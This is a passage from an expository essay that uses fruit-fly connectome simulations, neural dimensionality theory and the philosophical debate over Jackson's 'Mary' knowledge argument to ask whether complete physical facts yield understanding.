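*A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) describes a model of the whole fruit fly brain, with 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Each model neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers had to choose only one number, which sets how much one synapse affects the receiving neuron.

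Researchers tested the model on 106 types of neuron by predicting which ones would make a fly extend its proboscis, or feeding tube, if activated. The model picked out 11 types, and ten of them had that effect in real flies. So did four of the 95 types it ruled out. That is 95% accuracy, but predicting "no" every time would have scored 87%, because only 14 of the types have the effect. The model found ten of those 14, which is better evidence than its overall accuracy. The detailed wiring was essential. Sugar-sensing neurons activated the feeding muscle's neuron in every simulation with the correct connection strengths, but in only one of 100 after the researchers shuffled the strengths.

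Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, extended this approach to a fly's brain and nerve cord together. They kept Shiu and colleagues' settings and connected 172,433 neurons to a simulated body. Before running their tests, they wrote down what should happen when they activated each of 15 well-studied pathways. The model's behavior fully matched these predictions for seven of them.

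| What went wrong | What the model probably lacked |
|---|---|
| Activating the "Phantom" neurons did not trigger feeding | the brain's ongoing activity |
| The "Usnea" neurons seemed to have no role in feeding | signalling by small proteins |
| The escape neuron did not activate the jump muscle's neuron | electrical connections between neurons |
| Steering neurons turned the body the wrong way | the brain's ongoing activity |
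| Any smell activated about two-thirds of a group of neurons, not 5–10% | correct strengths and signs for some connections |

Phantom is an inhibitory neuron that connects to another inhibitory neuron, which normally holds back feeding. Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom triggers feeding by silencing this second neuron. But all the neurons in their model are silent until something activates them, so Phantom had nothing to silence. Even someone with unlimited reasoning ability couldn't tell from the wiring alone which neurons are already active in a living fly.

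Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly reached 95% of the smell sources in nine arenas, but only 18% after they rewired its neurons at random while keeping each neuron's number of connections. This is their most striking result, but it is less impressive than it sounds because they wrote the steering rule themselves. The rule turned the body according to the difference in smell between left and right, and the network supplied just one number, which set how strongly the fly approached or avoided the smell. When they fixed this number by hand in a simpler arena, a fly without the brain region that normally produces it reached every source. The experiment shows that the real wiring produces a suitable number, but not that it calculates where to turn.

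### If scientists could measure everything

Adding the missing facts to these models would make them more accurate, but not necessarily easier to understand. In *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience*, Gao and Ganguli (2015) imagined that neuroscientists could measure every connection, every signal and every change due to learning in a brain circuit.

They pointed out that researchers were already in this position with artificial neural networks, where they knew every connection, the activity of every neuron, the training rule and every training example. Yet, they wrote, "a meaningful understanding of how these networks work still eludes us". Jonas and Kording later made a similar point using a microprocessor whose activity they could record completely.

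Gao and Ganguli took their standard of understanding from the physicist Richard Feynman, who held that a person understands an equation if they can say something about its solutions without solving it. For example, an engineer can tell that water will speed up where a pipe narrows without simulating the flow. By this standard, nobody would understand a brain if they could predict what it would do only by running a complete simulation.

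Some researchers now face this problem with real simulations. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reviews models that simulate the individual neurons of large parts of a brain. It argues that these models are much harder to interpret than simpler models of whole populations of neurons, because they have many variables and assumptions and require a lot of computing.

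But Gao and Ganguli thought simple theories might still be found, because recordings of hundreds of neurons usually have far fewer dimensions than neurons. They worked out roughly how much data someone would need to find this simpler pattern. Suppose the activity has *K* dimensions, and a researcher records *M* neurons in *P* trials. It is enough for *M* and *P* both to be larger than *K*, and for

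SNR × √(*MP*) > *K*,

where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the activity has 20 dimensions and the SNR is 0.1, √(*MP*) must be above 200. Slightly more than 200 neurons and 200 trials would do, or 100 neurons and a little over 400 trials. The total number of neurons in the circuit doesn't appear in the formula. This is encouraging, because at the rate of progress in 2015, scientists would have needed more than a century to record all the neurons in a typical mammalian circuit.

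But the activity may look simple only because the experiments are simple. When a monkey reaches in one of eight directions, two numbers describe the task, the direction and the time since the reach began. If the neurons' activity changes smoothly with these numbers, it can't have many dimensions, however many neurons take part. Gao and Ganguli think simple tasks probably explain many of the results, so they recommend studying harder tasks rather than just recording more neurons.

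There is some evidence of simplicity in the wiring too. In *Predicting Neural Activity from Connectome Embedding Spaces*, Zhang, Zhang and Mihalas studied about a cubic millimetre of mouse brain where other scientists had recorded activity and mapped connections. They argue that only a small fraction of the information in the connectome seems to matter for the activity.

Shiu and colleagues switched neurons on and off in a model of the fly brain to find the ones that matter for feeding. They identified 47 that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding, and 14 of these were also necessary for the normal response. Those 14 are much easier to study than all 127,400 neurons in the model. This is good evidence that some behaviours have short explanations, but feeding is close to a reflex. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a network that has absorbed countless facts about the world can be summarised,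 and their doubts apply more to a human brain, which learns far more than a fly's.

### Does Mary lack a fact?

Even if scientists knew every physical fact about the brain and understood how it produces behaviour, they might still wonder why seeing red or tasting coffee feels like anything. Philosophers call these felt qualities *qualia* and disagree about whether physical facts are enough to explain them.

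In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Jackson (1982) imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She has never seen a colour, but she has learned every physical fact about colour vision from books and a black-and-white television. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism*, she knows completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and functional facts that follow from them. Then she leaves the room and sees something red.

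Jackson's argument has three steps:

1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing colours.
2. When she sees red, she learns something new, namely what seeing red is like.
3. Some facts about seeing colours are therefore not physical.

If the argument works, *physicalism* (the view that everything is physical) is false. Information Philosopher's *Frank Jackson* quotes Jackson as saying it seems "just obvious" that Mary will learn something.

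Mary resembles the unlimited reasoner in the reasoner test, because she already knows what follows from the physical facts. If she still learns a fact when she sees red, that fact was missing information in the strict sense, but of an unusual kind, because she couldn't have learned it from any amount of reading. The philosopher David Lewis rejected this view but illustrated it with Vegemite, a yeast spread, in a postscript to his *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*. On this view, no scientific information about Vegemite can teach a person who has never tasted it what it tastes like.

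Mary could also lack a fact without physicalism being false. Her teachers gave her everything they could put into words and diagrams, but perhaps that doesn't include every physical fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* lists this among the standard objections. The worm's connectome also looks complete but leaves out physical facts, although biologists could describe the missing signals once they found them. Anyone who uses this objection has to explain how a fact could be physical and still be impossible to teach from a textbook.

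### Knowing how

Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, agreed that Mary gains something when she sees red, but denied that it is a fact. He argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. Similarly, a person could read everything about riding a bicycle and still fall off because they need practice, even though they might not have missed any fact about bicycles.

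Schwarz, in *What the Ability Hypothesis Is Not*, warns that readers often miss the special sense in which Lewis uses "information". For Lewis, information rules out ways the world might be. Entropy also depends on how many possibilities remain open, so in these terms Lewis claims that Mary had no uncertainty left about colour vision before she saw red. On his view, seeing red gives her new abilities without ruling out any possibilities.

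Lewis's answer doesn't fit the two-part distinction. Mary has all the facts and can reason as long as she likes, yet she can't imagine red. The reasoner test implies that she is missing information, but Lewis says she isn't. On his view, the test gives the wrong result because it assumes that a person needs only facts and reasoning. Mary's problem is more like that of a novice who can't read code, except that she can't acquire the skill by studying.

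One objection is that knowing how to do something may be knowledge of a fact. For example, a cyclist may know that *this* is how to keep a bicycle upright. Mary would then learn a new fact when she gained her new abilities. *Lewis on Materialism and Experience* (2015) suggests that Lewis had a way to answer this objection. *The Know-How Response to Jackson's Knowledge Argument* (Raymont 1999) defends Jackson against both Lewis and Laurence Nemirow, who had proposed the same idea as Lewis.

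Another objection comes from experiences too detailed to remember. Someone looking at one of 2,000 shades on a paint chart knows what that shade looks like. A minute later, they may be unable to imagine it exactly or pick it out from its neighbours. They seem to have known what the experience was like without gaining a lasting ability. Lewis's defenders could say that the person had the abilities briefly, but then the abilities look more like a result of knowing what the shade is like than the knowledge itself.

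*Notes to Qualia* (Nida-Rümelin and O Conaill, 2019) describes the view of some philosophers that Mary learns an old fact in a new way when she sees red. Someone may know that George Orwell wrote *Animal Farm* without knowing that Eric Blair did, although Orwell was Blair's pen name. On this view, Mary already knew about the brain state that people have when they see red, and seeing red gives her a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about that state from her own experience.

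This comparison has a weakness, because a reader who hasn't heard of Blair also lacks an ordinary fact, that Orwell and Blair were the same man. If Mary's case is similar, she may have lacked a further fact too. The philosopher Derek Ball raises a different problem, arguing that Mary could have had the relevant concepts while still in the room, since people often get concepts from others without having the experience themselves.

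### Dennett's blue banana

Daniel Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. In his version of the story, her captors try to trick her by making a bright blue banana the first coloured thing she sees. Mary knows that bananas are yellow, and she knows exactly how blue and yellow would each affect her nervous system, including what thoughts they would cause. So she can tell at once that the banana is blue. As the encyclopedia article *Knowledge argument* summarises his view, Mary would "already know exactly what to expect of seeing red".

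Dennett thought readers doubt that Mary could work out what red is like because they imagine her knowing a great deal, rather than every physical fact. Someone who knew only a great deal might well be surprised on first seeing red. On this view, the obstacle is complexity. Mary has all the facts she needs, but readers can't follow her reasoning or even picture how much of it there would be.

Dennett's reply seriously weakens Jackson's claim that Mary would obviously learn something. People who can't work out what red is like from neuroscience have little reason to conclude that nobody could, just as a failed search for patterns in a pseudorandom generator's output doesn't show that there are none. But the reply doesn't prove that Mary could work it out, and nobody has shown, even in outline, how to deduce what red looks like from facts about neurons.

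The banana story may also show less than Dennett wanted. Mary could infer from her own reactions that she was seeing blue and still be surprised by how blue looks. Dennett would answer that once Mary has predicted all her reactions, including her thoughts and feelings about the colour, nothing is left to surprise her. The disagreement is therefore about whether an experience is anything more than its effects on what a person thinks, says and does. Jackson later gave up the argument and accepted physicalism.

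### Concepts that people can't form

The philosopher Colin McGinn argued in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989) that people will never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He thought that a natural property of the brain, which he called P, fully explains consciousness, but that human beings can't form the concept of P. He called a mind *cognitively closed* to a property if it can't form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey's mind, for example, is closed to electrons.

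McGinn considered the ways people might discover P. They can examine their own experiences, but this reveals nothing about the brain behind them. They can observe the brain, but they find only cells and signals arranged in space. They can also reason from what they observe, but McGinn thought this would lead only to more concepts of the same kind. Scientists arrived at the idea of atoms, for example, partly by imagining very small versions of things they could see.

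Jackson had already suggested, in a passage quoted in an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, that evolution is a reason to expect such limits. Human minds evolved to survive, and it is very unlikely that everything in the universe matters to survival, so people will probably never understand some part of it, perhaps a large part. His argument makes it plausible that human understanding has limits, but not that consciousness lies beyond them. Mathematicians understand a great deal about infinite sets, even though this can't have helped their ancestors survive.

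McGinn's claim about reasoning is the weakest step in his argument. Physicists describe an electron with a quantum state, which isn't a small version of anything people can see. They accepted this concept because it explained their measurements. Neuroscientists might arrive at an equally strange concept because it explains what people report about their experiences. McGinn could reply that such a concept would explain only the reports, but he would need a further argument that no concept reached this way could explain experience.

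Dennett objected that the comparison with monkeys is misleading, because a monkey can't even understand a question about electrons, whereas people understand questions about consciousness well enough to argue about them. This weakens McGinn's analogy but doesn't refute him, because someone may understand a question and still be unable to understand its answer.

These views locate the obstacle in different places.

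| View | What is lacking | What would help | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson in 1982 | a non-physical fact | seeing red | missing information |
| Mary's lessons are incomplete | a physical fact | seeing red | missing information |
| Dennett | the ability to take in all that Mary knows | far more reasoning power | complexity |
| Lewis | abilities to remember, imagine and recognise red | seeing red | lack of skill |
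| Mary learns an old fact in a new way | a phenomenal concept | seeing red | lack of a concept |
| McGinn | the concept of P | a different kind of mind | lack of a concept |

Jackson's and Dennett's views fit the distinction between missing information and complexity, as does the view that Mary's lessons are incomplete. The other three views need a further category for missing skills or concepts. McGinn's case belongs there because someone who lacks the concept of P wouldn't understand the facts about P even if told them. His case also seems to meet the definition of missing information, since that person lacks every fact about P and can't work these facts out.

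People might lack some concepts only because those concepts are too complex for them. Suppose a more capable species wrote down, in a formal language, a complete theory of P, the brain property that McGinn says explains consciousness. A person could apply its rules one at a time and perhaps calculate which brains are conscious, without understanding why. If a much larger memory would let that person understand the theory, the obstacle was complexity. McGinn claims that a larger memory wouldn't be enough, and nobody knows how to test this.

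Ordinary cases show that a missing concept can be a separate obstacle. The students who misread the department-store graph had every fact they needed, but many seem to have lacked or failed to use the concept of accumulation, which people can learn.
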